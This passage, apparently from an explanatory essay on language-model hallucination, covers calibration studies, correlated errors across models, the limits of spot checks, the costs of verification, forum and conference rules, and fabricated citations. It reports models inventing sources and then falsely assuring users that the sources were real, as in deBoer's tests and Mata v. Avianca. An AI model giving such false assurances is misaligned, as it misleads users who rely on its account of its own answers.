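When people were completely sure, they were right only 81% of the time, much like GPT-4o. But they judged their chances better than the models when they had doubts. People who put their chances at 50% were right 54% of the time. For GPT-4o and o1, a drop of 10 points in stated confidence went with a drop of about 25 points in accuracy, so their stated confidence fell too little.

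So the critics were right about the models of that time, at least on these questions. A colleague with a reputation to protect would probably be even more careful than strangers on a survey site. The difference now depends heavily on the model, since some recent ones decline most of the factual questions they can't answer.

### Do models get the overall picture right?

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test of the defender's claim about details. The researchers tested 15 models without web access on 1,042 questions that legal experts had reviewed. On four-option multiple-choice questions, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right and the worst got 57.7%.

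Models did much worse on written answers. A grader compared each answer with an expert's and scored its factual correctness from 0 to 1, and no model averaged above about 0.45. Answers also lost marks for leaving things out, so this score doesn't mean that 45% of them were right. On a subset of 350 questions, another grader checked the laws and rulings that the models cited. Only about half were correct, and the rest were either the wrong authority or didn't exist.

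This pattern is roughly what the defender would predict. Picking the right rule out of four isn't the same as understanding a field, but it comes closer than recalling an article's number does. In law, though, the details are much of what a client pays for, and an accurate account of how bankruptcy generally works won't help someone who files under the wrong provision.

One participant in the thread gave a counterexample. They had relied heavily on models for a research project in February 2025, then read up on parts of it without using models and concluded that their big picture had been very misleading. This is one case, and the models were older. But an overall picture can be wrong even if every detail is right, because something important is missing, and checking the details won't reveal that. The defender had just used a model to learn about data-center security and was pretty sure they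 roughly understood it, but a newcomer isn't well placed to judge that. One critic suggested a sensible compromise of using the model's account as a foundation for reading better sources, and not reporting it before doing that reading.

Some subjects are riskier than others. The 15 models averaged 81% on multiple-choice questions about labor law and 71% on procedural and administrative law. The type of question matters too. In *HalluScore* (2026), a test in Arabic, false premises and confusing wording led every model to hallucinate, while plain knowledge questions produced the fewest hallucinations.

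The critics' underlying point still holds. Even in labor law, the average model missed about one question in five. All 15 models missed a question about the makeup of Colombia's Congress, probably because the right option was "none of the above" and they tended to choose concrete answers. Someone who had watched a model answer several questions about the Congress correctly would have had no reason to expect it to miss that one.

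### Do models hallucinate less than people?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested at a company event in May 2025 that AI models probably hallucinate less than humans, though he said it depends on how one measures it. He added that models "hallucinate in more surprising ways" (Business Today, *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now*, 2025).

It depends a great deal on the measurement. Suppose someone asks a hundred passersby when the bridge in the earlier example opened. Nearly all will say they have no idea, so they hallucinate less than a model that answers 1931. If the quiz requires an answer, nearly all of them will be wrong, and the model may well beat them. A fair comparison would have to:

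- give people and models the same questions, drawn from those that users really ask;
- give them the same access to books and search;
- let both decline to answer, and count only confident errors;
- use the people whom the model would replace, who may be experts;
- hide from the graders who wrote each answer.

No study described here does all of this for questions in general, but one comes close for a single task. *Clinical Text Summarization*, a 2023 preprint, compared medical experts' summaries of medical records with those of language models adapted to the task. The models' summaries contained hallucinations less often. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, 45% of the models' summaries were judged comparable to the experts' overall and 36% were judged better. This supports Amodei's claim for one task, in which the models were given the source text. The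 same checklist reports hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6% across studies of medical summarization, so another model or type of record could easily give a different result.

The reasoning experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that people hallucinate less than GPT-4o, contrary to Amodei's remark. People were wrong as often as the model but much less confident, so they hallucinated less if a hallucination is a confident error. Amodei may still be right about some models and some tasks, but his general claim was a guess, and he presented it that way.

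His point about surprising errors may matter more for trust. In the same experiment, people's confidence in their answers barely correlated with the models' confidence in theirs (0.08), so someone who finds a question easy can't assume that a model's confidence will be high. This can help a person who is stuck, who still gets a model answer of about average quality, but it also makes common sense a poor guide to which answers to check.

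Another objection is that people respond to being wrong differently from models. In *Can't help hallucinating*, Wee describes a friend who insisted that Wee had claimed to have three brothers, when Wee has only two. Wee argues that people and models both make such mistakes, but that what they do about them matters a great deal. This is a fair reason to trust a person more over time, if the person learns from the correction, but it doesn't show whether people or models are wrong more often today.

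### What does one posted failure prove?

Forum users often support a claim about a model with a screenshot of one bad answer. The strength of this evidence depends on how the screenshot came to be posted.

Suppose model A errs on 10% of questions and model B on 20%. A coin toss decides which model gets a randomly chosen question, and the answer is wrong. B is twice as likely as A to err, so the odds are 2 to 1 that the answer came from B. A single error is therefore modest evidence that the model is the less reliable one.

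Now suppose that 100 people each ask A one question, another 100 each ask B one, and they post only failures. The chance that at least one failure appears is

$$1-0.9^{100}\approx 99.997\%\ \text{for A},\qquad 1-0.8^{100}> 99.999999\%\ \text{for B}.$$

A reader was almost certain to see a failure from either model, so seeing one barely helps to tell them apart. It moves the odds that the model is B rather than A from even to about 1.00003 to 1. The *number* of failures would help, since B should produce about 20 and A about 10, but only if the reader knew how many people had asked and how many failures went unposted.

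With a popular model, even a very low error rate can produce many screenshots of errors. If a billion people each asked one question and the model failed once in a million, users would have a thousand failures to post.

Selection also affects what people conclude from their own experience. In the replies to a Hacker News comment by wavefrontbakc, one user had begun to suspect that people were making up their stories of absurd AI advice. Another, ben_w, had seen enough strange output to be more charitable. If a model gives a stupid reply 1% of the time and newcomers try four prompts each, about 1 in 25 will see one and may decide that the technology is extremely dumb. The other 24 will see nothing wrong and may conclude, on equally little evidence, that it's reliable. The two groups can therefore disagree even when everyone reports their experience honestly.

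### DeBoer's induced fabrications

About a week after GPT-5's release, the writer Freddie deBoer deliberately collected failures by asking GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for quotations and citations on very specific questions. *LLM Hallucination Seems Like a Very Big Problem, Not a Mere Speedbump* describes how the models invented sources. When he pointed this out, they responded with an apology, an assurance that the next source was real, and another invented source.

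He was looking for prompts that would cause this, so his examples show that the failure exists and is easy to produce with that kind of request, but not how often an ordinary user will encounter it.

DeBoer doesn't think benchmarks can measure it either. He thinks only the steady accumulation of millions of prompts and responses can. That's a reasonable standard, but the record has to include responses in which nothing went wrong, and the embarrassing examples he found online leave those out. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) counts both, on a much smaller scale. Of 400 real conversations, 163 (40.8%) contained a hallucination. The rate was 60% for conversations about math and also for those about dates. The models are at least a year old, and a single false statement is enough for a whole conversation to count as containing a hallucination. Still, these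 results support deBoer's worry much better than his own examples do.

DeBoer's examples show, even without an error rate, that models said sources were verified when those sources didn't exist. If a model says this about real and invented sources alike, the assurance is no evidence that a source is real, and readers should ignore it. He worries that many ChatGPT users won't know to ignore it.

### How much can a spot check show?

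People can estimate how reliable a model is on their own questions by checking a sample of its claims, but a small sample gives a less precise estimate than most people expect.

Suppose someone checks 20 of a model's claims and finds that 5 are false. The obvious estimate of the error rate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%, or from one claim in eleven to about one in two. Five or more errors would be unlikely if the true rate were 9%, as would five or fewer if it were 49%, but both are possible.

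A clean result is also weaker than it looks. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of finding no errors in 20 claims is $(1-p)^{20}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result doesn't rule out at the usual standard:

$$(1-p)^{20}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 14\%.$$

Someone would have to check 59 claims without finding an error to bring that upper limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

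The LessWrong critic's spot checks went badly while the defender was satisfied. The defender suspected that they were asking about different things, which is a more likely explanation than luck. Neither gave figures, but if one had found 5 errors in 20 claims and the other none in 20, a split that lopsided would happen only about 5% of the time if the true error rate were the same for both. If they were asking about different things, neither can use the other's result to predict how often the model will be wrong for them.

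These calculations assume that the checker picks claims at random, but people tend to pick the ones that are easy to look up. Doyle, on a San Diego State University website, describes a chatbot that identified a picture as Charing Cross in London and added that there was a major junction there. The junction was real and easy to confirm on Wikipedia, but the chatbot had made up the identification, the one thing Doyle couldn't check. Suppose an answer contains 15 easy claims with a 2% error rate and 5 hard ones with a 40% error rate. Checking only the easy ones would suggest that the answer is nearly perfect, when two of the hard claims are probably false. It's better to number the claims and choose some at random before seeing which are easy to check.

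### Is a second model's agreement good confirmation?

The LessWrong defender sometimes asked several models the same question instead of looking up the answer, which can help. Anand (2025) had 11 cheap models sort customer-service messages into categories such as billing and refunds, and compared how often one model was wrong with how often two or four were wrong together. The last column shows the rates expected if their errors were independent.

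| Models consulted | All wrong | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% |
| 4 | 1% | 0.04% |

Consulting four models reduced undetected errors from 14% to 1% for very little money. The 1% was still about 25 times what independent errors would produce, because the models tended to fail on the same messages.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the main study of this, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

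Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Users who consult two of the best models may therefore get less independent answers than they would expect from different companies.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and they agree on an answer. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, that answer has about a 98% chance of being right. Now suppose that on half the questions one model gets wrong, the other is wrong as well, and that they then choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They are both right on 70% of questions and agree on a wrong answer on 6%, so the chance that a shared answer is right is

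$$\frac{0.70}{0.70+0.06}\approx 92\%.$$

Agreement is still useful because it raises the chance that the answer is correct from 80% to 92%. But the remaining 8% risk of error is four times what you would estimate if you assumed independence.

The overlap was greater still in Colombian law, where models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models got 84.3% right, below the best single model's 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, which is a little harsh, because the vote beat 11 of the 15 models. It would help someone who didn't know which model was best. In an older study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 questions out of about 12,000, and sometimes all 37 gave the same wrong answer. (Some of these may be questions whose official answer is wrong.)

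All of this evidence comes from questions with a fixed list of options. If two models name the same obscure author, they are much less likely to have agreed by chance, because there are so many wrong names to choose from. But they could still have learned the same mistake from the same web page.

Using a second model to grade the first one's answer has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted the errors it shared with them.

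Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement, since it means at least one of them is wrong. It may also be very common. A Hacker News thread from May 2026, *Five frontier LLMs disagree on 67% of 1k real-world fact-check claims*, discusses a study with that result. Readers objected that many of the claims concerned events after the models' training data ended, so the rate is probably lower for older facts. Comparing models is an easy and effective way to decide what to look up, but evidence settles the matter better than another answer from memory. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims. The models were poor at predicting professional fact-checkers' ratings, but did better when given selected evidence.

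### When is checking worth its cost?

DeBoer makes a good argument against telling users to verify everything. These systems are meant to save human effort, and verifying every answer uses up much of the effort saved. A software engineer commenting on his post went further, saying that in most professional work, checking a model's output takes longer than doing the job oneself.

Nobody applies that standard to other sources, however. Gans, in *What is the optimal level of hallucination*, remarks that nearly everything is unreliable in some way, including the books he has written. Checking an answer is worthwhile if

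$$p \times L > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the answer is wrong, $L$ is the harm done by relying on a wrong one, and $c$ is the cost of the check. (This assumes that the check would catch the error.) If 5% of answers are wrong and a check takes three minutes, it pays whenever a mistake would cost more than an hour. That covers a dosage or a quotation for publication, but not most things people ask out of curiosity.

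Whether to use the model at all is a separate question, which depends on how long checking its answers takes compared with doing the work without it. Suppose a lawyer needs 60 minutes to find a suitable court case. Asking a model takes 1 minute, checking its suggestion takes 5, and 20% of the time the suggestion is wrong and the lawyer has to start again. The average is then $1+5+0.2\times 60=18$ minutes. If checking takes 55 minutes, the average is 68, which is longer than working without the model. The engineer is right about work like this, where checking an answer takes almost as long as finding one.

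This is why a high error rate can be tolerable. In the same LessWrong thread, someone setting up a recording studio with a model's help estimated that it made up menus and other details about half the time, but still found it more effective than Google. They could try each suggestion in moments, see at once whether it had worked, and send the model a photograph of the actual screen. People can also check code by running it, but Willison warns that code can run without errors and still do the wrong thing, so someone has to test what it does.

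Checking one's own work for mistakes is another good use. A LessWrong participant who had published a post based on a serious misreading of a paper thought a model would have caught the error immediately. If the model flags a mistake that isn't there, the author loses a few minutes rechecking the paper. If it misses a real one, the author is no worse off, unless they assume the work is correct because the model found nothing wrong.

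Deciding how much to trust a model is hardest for users who know too little to check its answers. In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues let people revise their answers after seeing a model's. Among those who had been less sure of themselves, accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points, but overconfidence rose by 7.0. When they could also see how confident the model was, accuracy rose by 11.9 points and overconfidence by 14.1. They benefited from the model's advice but overestimated how far they could rely on it. A user who can't check an answer can reasonably use it to decide what to read next, but should be slower to spend money based on it.

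## When is a charge of hallucination a charge against a person?

A charge of hallucination becomes a charge against a person when that person passes on the model's statement as their own. A reference that a model invents in a private chat misleads only the user. But if the user then posts it in an argument, readers will assume that the user has seen the work, and they can reasonably blame the user when it turns out not to exist. This holds even if the user's conclusion is true, because readers need a real source to check the claim.

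Many forum users think this is nothing new. In March 2026, basilikum asked in *Ask HN* how other Hacker News users deal with people who trust language models. ddawson replied that people are responsible for getting things right, whether they rely on a model, use bad sources or "hallucinate on their own".

A fabricated reference shows that the author didn't check the entry, but the author may still have read a real paper. After a company reported fabricated references in papers from the 2025 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, NeurIPS replied that authors might have given a model a partial description of a work and asked for a formatted entry. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) quotes the reply. The model could then have garbled the details of a paper the authors knew well. That is careless, but much less serious than citing evidence nobody has seen.

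### Four different accusations

Someone who writes "you got this from ChatGPT" may be making any of four accusations, which need different evidence.

| Accusation | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| You used a model | An admission, or a chatbot's remark left in the text | A polished style |
| You didn't check its output | A reference to a work that doesn't exist | A wrong page number |
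| You didn't disclose it | Proof of use, where the rules require disclosure | Proof of use alone |
| You defended the error once shown it | What you wrote after the correction | A request for time to look |

Using a model can be a fault where people expect to hear from a person. The maintainers of the programming language Rust often found that contributors had pasted reviewers' comments into a model and posted its replies. The Rust Project's *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026) calls this a breach of trust, because reviewers assume they are talking to someone who wants to do good work. The complaint would apply even if every pasted reply were accurate.

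Defending an error after someone has exposed it comes closest to dishonesty. In the best-known court case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers in New York cited six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The opposing side couldn't find them, and the judge ordered the lawyers to produce copies. They filed texts that ChatGPT had also written. The court then checked one of the cases with the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided it, and the clerk confirmed that it didn't exist. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, and wrote that things would have looked quite different if they had come clean when the other side first raised the problem.

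Researchers at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information were just as careless as the lawyers, but they handled their mistake better because they admitted it without being forced to. A model had made up eleven references in one of their papers, and they withdrew it soon after publication, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*.

### Forum rules

Forums mostly regulate who wrote a text, which is only partly related to whether it is true. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers written with ChatGPT in December 2022, days after its release. Its moderators were concerned about accuracy, because people were posting many answers that looked right but were often wrong. Wikipedia's editors adopted a narrower rule in August 2025, which let administrators delete an article without the usual discussion if a model had evidently written it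 and no person had reviewed it. References to nonexistent works are among the accepted signs of this.

The Hacker News guidelines tell users not to post generated or AI-edited comments, because the site "is for conversation between humans". Before this became a written rule, the moderator dang had explained that the site had never allowed generated comments, even long before ChatGPT. Opponents think a comment's value depends on its content. *Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN* calls it a fallacy to dismiss an insightful comment because of its origin, and asks why a model's edits are worse than a friend's. This defense works well for a comment whose argument readers can judge for themselves, but less well for one that reports facts or experiences, which readers have to take on trust.

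LessWrong bases its current rule on trust of this kind. Under the moderators' first policy, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, established users had to vouch for everything in a post, leave out anything they hadn't verified, and spend at least a minute on every 50 words. They also had to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant, a requirement that in practice amounted to a ban, which moderators enforced unevenly.

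A policy that LessWrong adopted in March 2026 requires authors to put text that a model wrote or substantially edited in a marked block that names the model. The rule doesn't cover light editing or human prose about facts that a model helped to find. Software rejects posts that look too much like unmarked model output. The moderators reason that readers may ask why an author is so confident of something, and that it is bad if the answer is that the author didn't write the sentence and doesn't really believe it.

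An established author objected that several of his popular posts had involved a lot of help from a model, and offered to say that he stood by the content as if he had written it all himself. A moderator replied that people, including some of the forum's most respected users, are surprisingly bad at judging whether this is true of their own posts. But authors can ask for an exemption before they publish, and the moderators did not object to these posts.

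The labeling rule doesn't settle a charge of hallucination. If an author asks a model for a historical fact, believes the wrong answer and puts it in their own words, the rule doesn't require a label. Another author could check every fact in a model's draft and still break the rule by posting it without a label.

Disclosure has also been unreliable when left to authors. The EA Forum (2026) found that some people added unnecessary disclaimers, while others posted low-effort generated text and claimed to have edited it substantially. In July 2026 its moderators decided to try labeling posts automatically, using scores from Pangram, a commercial detector.

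### Rules for research papers

Research institutions focus more directly on whether authors checked the model's output. arXiv is the main server for papers that haven't yet been peer reviewed. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who clearly hadn't checked a model's output. After the ban, they could submit only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue had accepted. His examples of conclusive evidence were hallucinated references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as a note that a table's data are illustrative and the authors should fill in the real numbers.

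Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a somewhat more lenient practice to the CERN Courier (2026) in July. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year is up. The peer-review requirement applies only in some cases and usually ends after three papers.

Co-authors normally share the blame if they agreed to have their names on the paper, so arXiv can ban someone who never used a model or saw the faulty entry. It's fair to say that this person signed a paper without checking it, but the ban isn't evidence that they deceived anyone. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv leaves it to the group to find and punish whoever posted the paper without clearance.

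arXiv still allows AI in research if the authors disclose it, The Insider (2026) reports. One researcher objected in Nature that banned authors will do their research elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this doesn't justify letting them post it on arXiv.

Conferences agree that authors are responsible for their references but differ on disclosure. In 2026, ICLR, another major machine-learning conference, required authors to disclose any use of a language model and said it would reject papers for extensive undisclosed use. That year, NeurIPS required authors to verify their citations but not to report routine help with grammar or basic coding. For position papers, however, NeurIPS allowed models to do little more than copy-edit the final text and required authors to state how they had used them. So someone who accuses an author of hiding a model's help needs to check which rules applied.

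### What the audits found

GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported over 100 fabricated citations in at least 53 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025, or about 1.1% of those checked. One paper had 15, and some of its entries had X's in place of the last digits of an identifier, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. Other entries combined or paraphrased real titles, or expanded an author's initials into the wrong names.

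GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but placeholder digits are hard to explain innocently. There is also some confirmation from an author, New York University professor Cho Kyung-hyun, who publicly apologized after a NeurIPS paper he had co-authored turned out to contain fabricated references, Korea JoongAng Daily reports.

In 2026, the organizers of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, ran their own check on papers they had already accepted and were preparing for publication. Software flagged possible problems, and senior members of the program committee reviewed every flagged citation to confirm that the cited work didn't exist. ACL rejected over 100 of the accepted papers, though their authors may resubmit them through the normal process. This is stronger evidence than an automated count because experts reviewed each case.

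Fabricated references are still rare in most fields, but their number is growing fast. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, summarizes a Columbia University team's audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, in which the share with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026. A later study by the same team of 500,000 papers in science, engineering and computer science found a rise from 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 435 over roughly the same period.

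The institutions disagree about whether one fabricated reference discredits the rest of a paper. In the arXiv announcement reproduced by FlowingData (2026), Dietterich concludes that "we can't trust anything in the paper". NeurIPS told GPTZero that incorrect references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. ACL's chairs side with arXiv and consider using a model to generate a false citation as bad as inventing one yourself.

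NeurIPS seems right that a hallucinated reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's content, and arXiv seems right that it makes the paper harder to trust. Readers can check a mathematical proof line by line whatever the reference list looks like, but they can't see how carefully the authors collected their data. A reference that the authors plainly never looked at is a reason to worry that they were careless with the data too. A strict rule makes sense for moderators, who receive tens of thousands of submissions a month and can't investigate each one. A person arguing about one paper usually has time to check the part that matters.

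Intent also explains some of the difference. ACL's comparison is reasonable as a rule about responsibility, since the false entry harms readers either way. But it goes too far as a description of the author because, unlike someone who makes up a source, someone who trusts a model may not know the source is false. In a survey of 97 researchers that Tay cites, 41.5% copied formatted references without checking them, which is a bad habit when chatbots can invent references but isn't fraud.

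### False accusations

Real references often look fabricated. In a small test, Tay ran 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two AI search tools for academic papers, through an automatic checker. The checker flagged seven as particularly suspicious, but when he looked them up by hand, he found that all seven were real.

Some had changed title between versions, and others had a wrong first author or year. One title, "Cite Unseen", had lost its first word. Several lacked a DOI, the permanent code that publishers register for a paper, so the checker had to rely on the title alone. Tay also found a dead link in one of the tools, which he attributed to an error in the underlying database.

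A false-alarm rate of 7% sounds tolerable, but most papers have dozens of references. If a paper has 40 real ones and errors are independent, the chance that the checker flags at least one is

$$1-0.93^{40}\approx 95\%.$$

If one of 277 biomedical papers contains a fabricated reference, the checker will flag about 261 of the 276 honest papers, even if it always catches the fabrication. A flagged paper then has less than a 0.4% chance of containing a fabrication. Tay's sample is small, and a carefully prepared reference list should cause fewer false alarms. But even if the checker wrongly flagged only 1% of references, the chance would be about 1 in 92. A flag is therefore a good reason to look up a reference, as ACL's reviewers did, but far too little evidence to accuse anyone.

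*Machine learning research is not serious research* suggests calling a reference hallucinated if an average reader can't identify the cited work in a reasonable time. This sensibly excuses a wrong year or a misspelled name. But an average reader might also fail to find a regional engineering report that exists only on paper, so one reader's failed search isn't enough to show that a reference is hallucinated.

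Detectors of machine-written text lead to a different kind of false accusation. PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector* reports a complaint from a researcher whose paper NeurIPS rejected in 2026 on the basis of a Pangram score. The researcher ran the same detector on papers by the chairs of the position-paper track, and it rated them between 24% and 69% AI-generated. This doesn't establish that the detector was wrong, because the chairs may have used a model. To measure false alarms, someone would have to test the detector on text that people are known to have written without a model.

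EA Forum moderators, on the other hand, found Pangram "remarkably accurate" in their own use. A low score doesn't prove that an author worked alone, either, since all four posts that the LessWrong author described as heavily assisted scored zero on that forum's detector. Even a perfect detector would show only who wrote the words, not whether a statement was false or whether the author had failed to check it.

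People sometimes make the accusation without believing it. In the *Ask HN* thread, a commenter told lovelearning, who had defended models as one source among many, to "burn more tokens" on a reply. When lovelearning objected that the assumption was wrong, the commenter replied that it was an insult rather than an assumption.

### Checking one reference

Suppose a post about the bridge cites a 2019 paper by Hale and Brandt, "Fatigue cracking in riveted truss bridges". (Neither the authors nor the paper is real.) The link is dead, and someone replies that a chatbot must have made the paper up. A fair check might go like this:

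1. **Search for the exact title in quotation marks**, in a general search engine and a scholarly index. Nothing comes up. This is suspicious, but titles change between versions.
2. **Look up the identifier.** A DOI should lead to a page with the same title, authors and year. This citation doesn't give one, so the step settles nothing. A DOI that led to a paper about fisheries would have been a much worse sign.
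3. **Find the authors' publication lists.** Brandt's university page lists a 2020 article with Hale called "Fatigue in riveted trusses". The subject and authors match, so the cited paper may be an earlier version.
4. **Look for an archived copy of the dead link.** The Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages, has a 2019 draft with exactly the title in the post. The reference is real, and the accusation was wrong.
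5. **Read the relevant passage.** The post says that Hale and Brandt found cracks in half of all riveted bridges. The draft reports cracks in half of the joints they tested, all from one bridge.

The critic was wrong about the reference but still has a fair objection to the claim. People who check only that the paper exists will miss such errors, which were several times as common as faulty references in the HalluHard tests with web search. Tay similarly notes that academic search tools can use ordinary code to confirm that a cited paper was among the search results but can't guarantee that the model has described it correctly.

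If steps 1 to 4 had failed, the critic could have checked the journal's contents page. If a different article is on the cited pages, the citation is wrong, though the error may only be in the volume number. As a last resort, the critic could have asked the person who posted the reference for a copy. Asking a chatbot whether the work exists doesn't help. One of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* did that, and ChatGPT's answer was that an invented case was real.

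### When each side calls the other dishonest

People who argue about hallucination also accuse each other of bad faith. Critics say that defenders dismiss the problem, and defenders say that critics post selected failures. Such failures are poor evidence of how often a model errs, but posting them isn't necessarily dishonest.

deBoer makes the critics' charge at length. He complains that whenever he raises hallucination, defenders tell him to verify everything and write better prompts. But that reply concedes that models hallucinate. The defenders disagree with him about how much it matters, which is a dispute about costs and doesn't suggest that anyone is hiding the problem. He also names two podcast hosts, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, but his specific complaint is that they dismiss people who say models don't really reason. One can think they are wrong about that without concluding that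 they are misleading anyone about error rates.

This evidence doesn't support the opposite charge against DeBoer either, because he told readers that he was trying to induce hallucinations. It is honest for a critic to pick out failures if he says he is doing so.

Showing that a defender was dishonest would require evidence that they didn't believe what they said. A company executive might publicly call a product reliable after reading internal test results that showed the opposite. A commenter might keep quoting a low hallucination rate after acknowledging that it came from a different model. Evidence against a critic would be similar. The critic might run a prompt twenty times, get one failure, and post it with the claim that the model "always" does this. Or they might crop out the instruction that told the model to make something up.

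Neither a financial interest in one side nor being wrong is enough to show that someone is lying. By the standard applied to models, a person who sincerely believes that hallucination is nearly solved is mistaken rather than lying. The same goes for someone whose bad experience with an old model convinced them that models get everything wrong.

A dispute in the *Ask HN* thread shows how stubbornness can look like bad faith. The commenter dalke reported that Google's AI had said the children in the *Peanuts* comic strip traditionally have four fingers on each hand. A few hundred of the original strips showed five, unless an object or the angle hid one. Lovelearning searched the web, found a magazine article that said the number varied in the film version, and concluded that the answer was sometimes four and sometimes five. Dalke thought this looked like trusting Google's AI over one's own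 eyes.

Lovelearning was probably wrong, because the strips are better evidence than an article about a film. But lovelearning admitted to knowing little about *Peanuts*, gave a source and explained the doubt, as an honest but mistaken person would. Under the Hacker News guidelines, users should assume good faith and respond to the strongest plausible interpretation of a comment. Here, that interpretation would have been that the sources conflicted.

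### What a fair accusation should include

LessWrong's earlier policy asked anyone quoting a model in order to discuss it to say which model it was and how they had prompted it. A fair accusation that a model hallucinated needs a little more:

- the exact model, and the date of the conversation;
- the settings, including reasoning effort and whether web search was on;
- the full prompt, with any custom instructions or attached files;
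- the complete transcript, so that readers can see what came before the error;
- the number of attempts, including those in which nothing went wrong;
- the check that showed the statement to be false.

In the bridge example, this could be as short as: "On November 3, with search off and low effort, this model gave 1931 in four of five new conversations. The prompt and transcripts are below. The county's record of the opening ceremony says 1934." Anyone who doubts it can repeat the test. The argument about ChatGPT's made-up quotations from a PDF made progress because the accuser had shared the conversation and someone else could try the same file.

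An accusation against a person should start with what the accuser looked for and couldn't find. For example, the accuser could write, "I searched for this title and checked both authors' publication lists, but I can't find the paper. Do you have a copy?" This question is easy to answer if the paper exists, and it gives someone who relied on a model a chance to admit it before they commit to defending the reference.

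The person accused should produce the source or withdraw the claim that depends on it. If the reference was fabricated, they should visibly correct the original post, say how the error got there, and check the other references, since a model that invented one may well have invented more. A replacement reference from the same chatbot counts as a correction only if they have read the new source.
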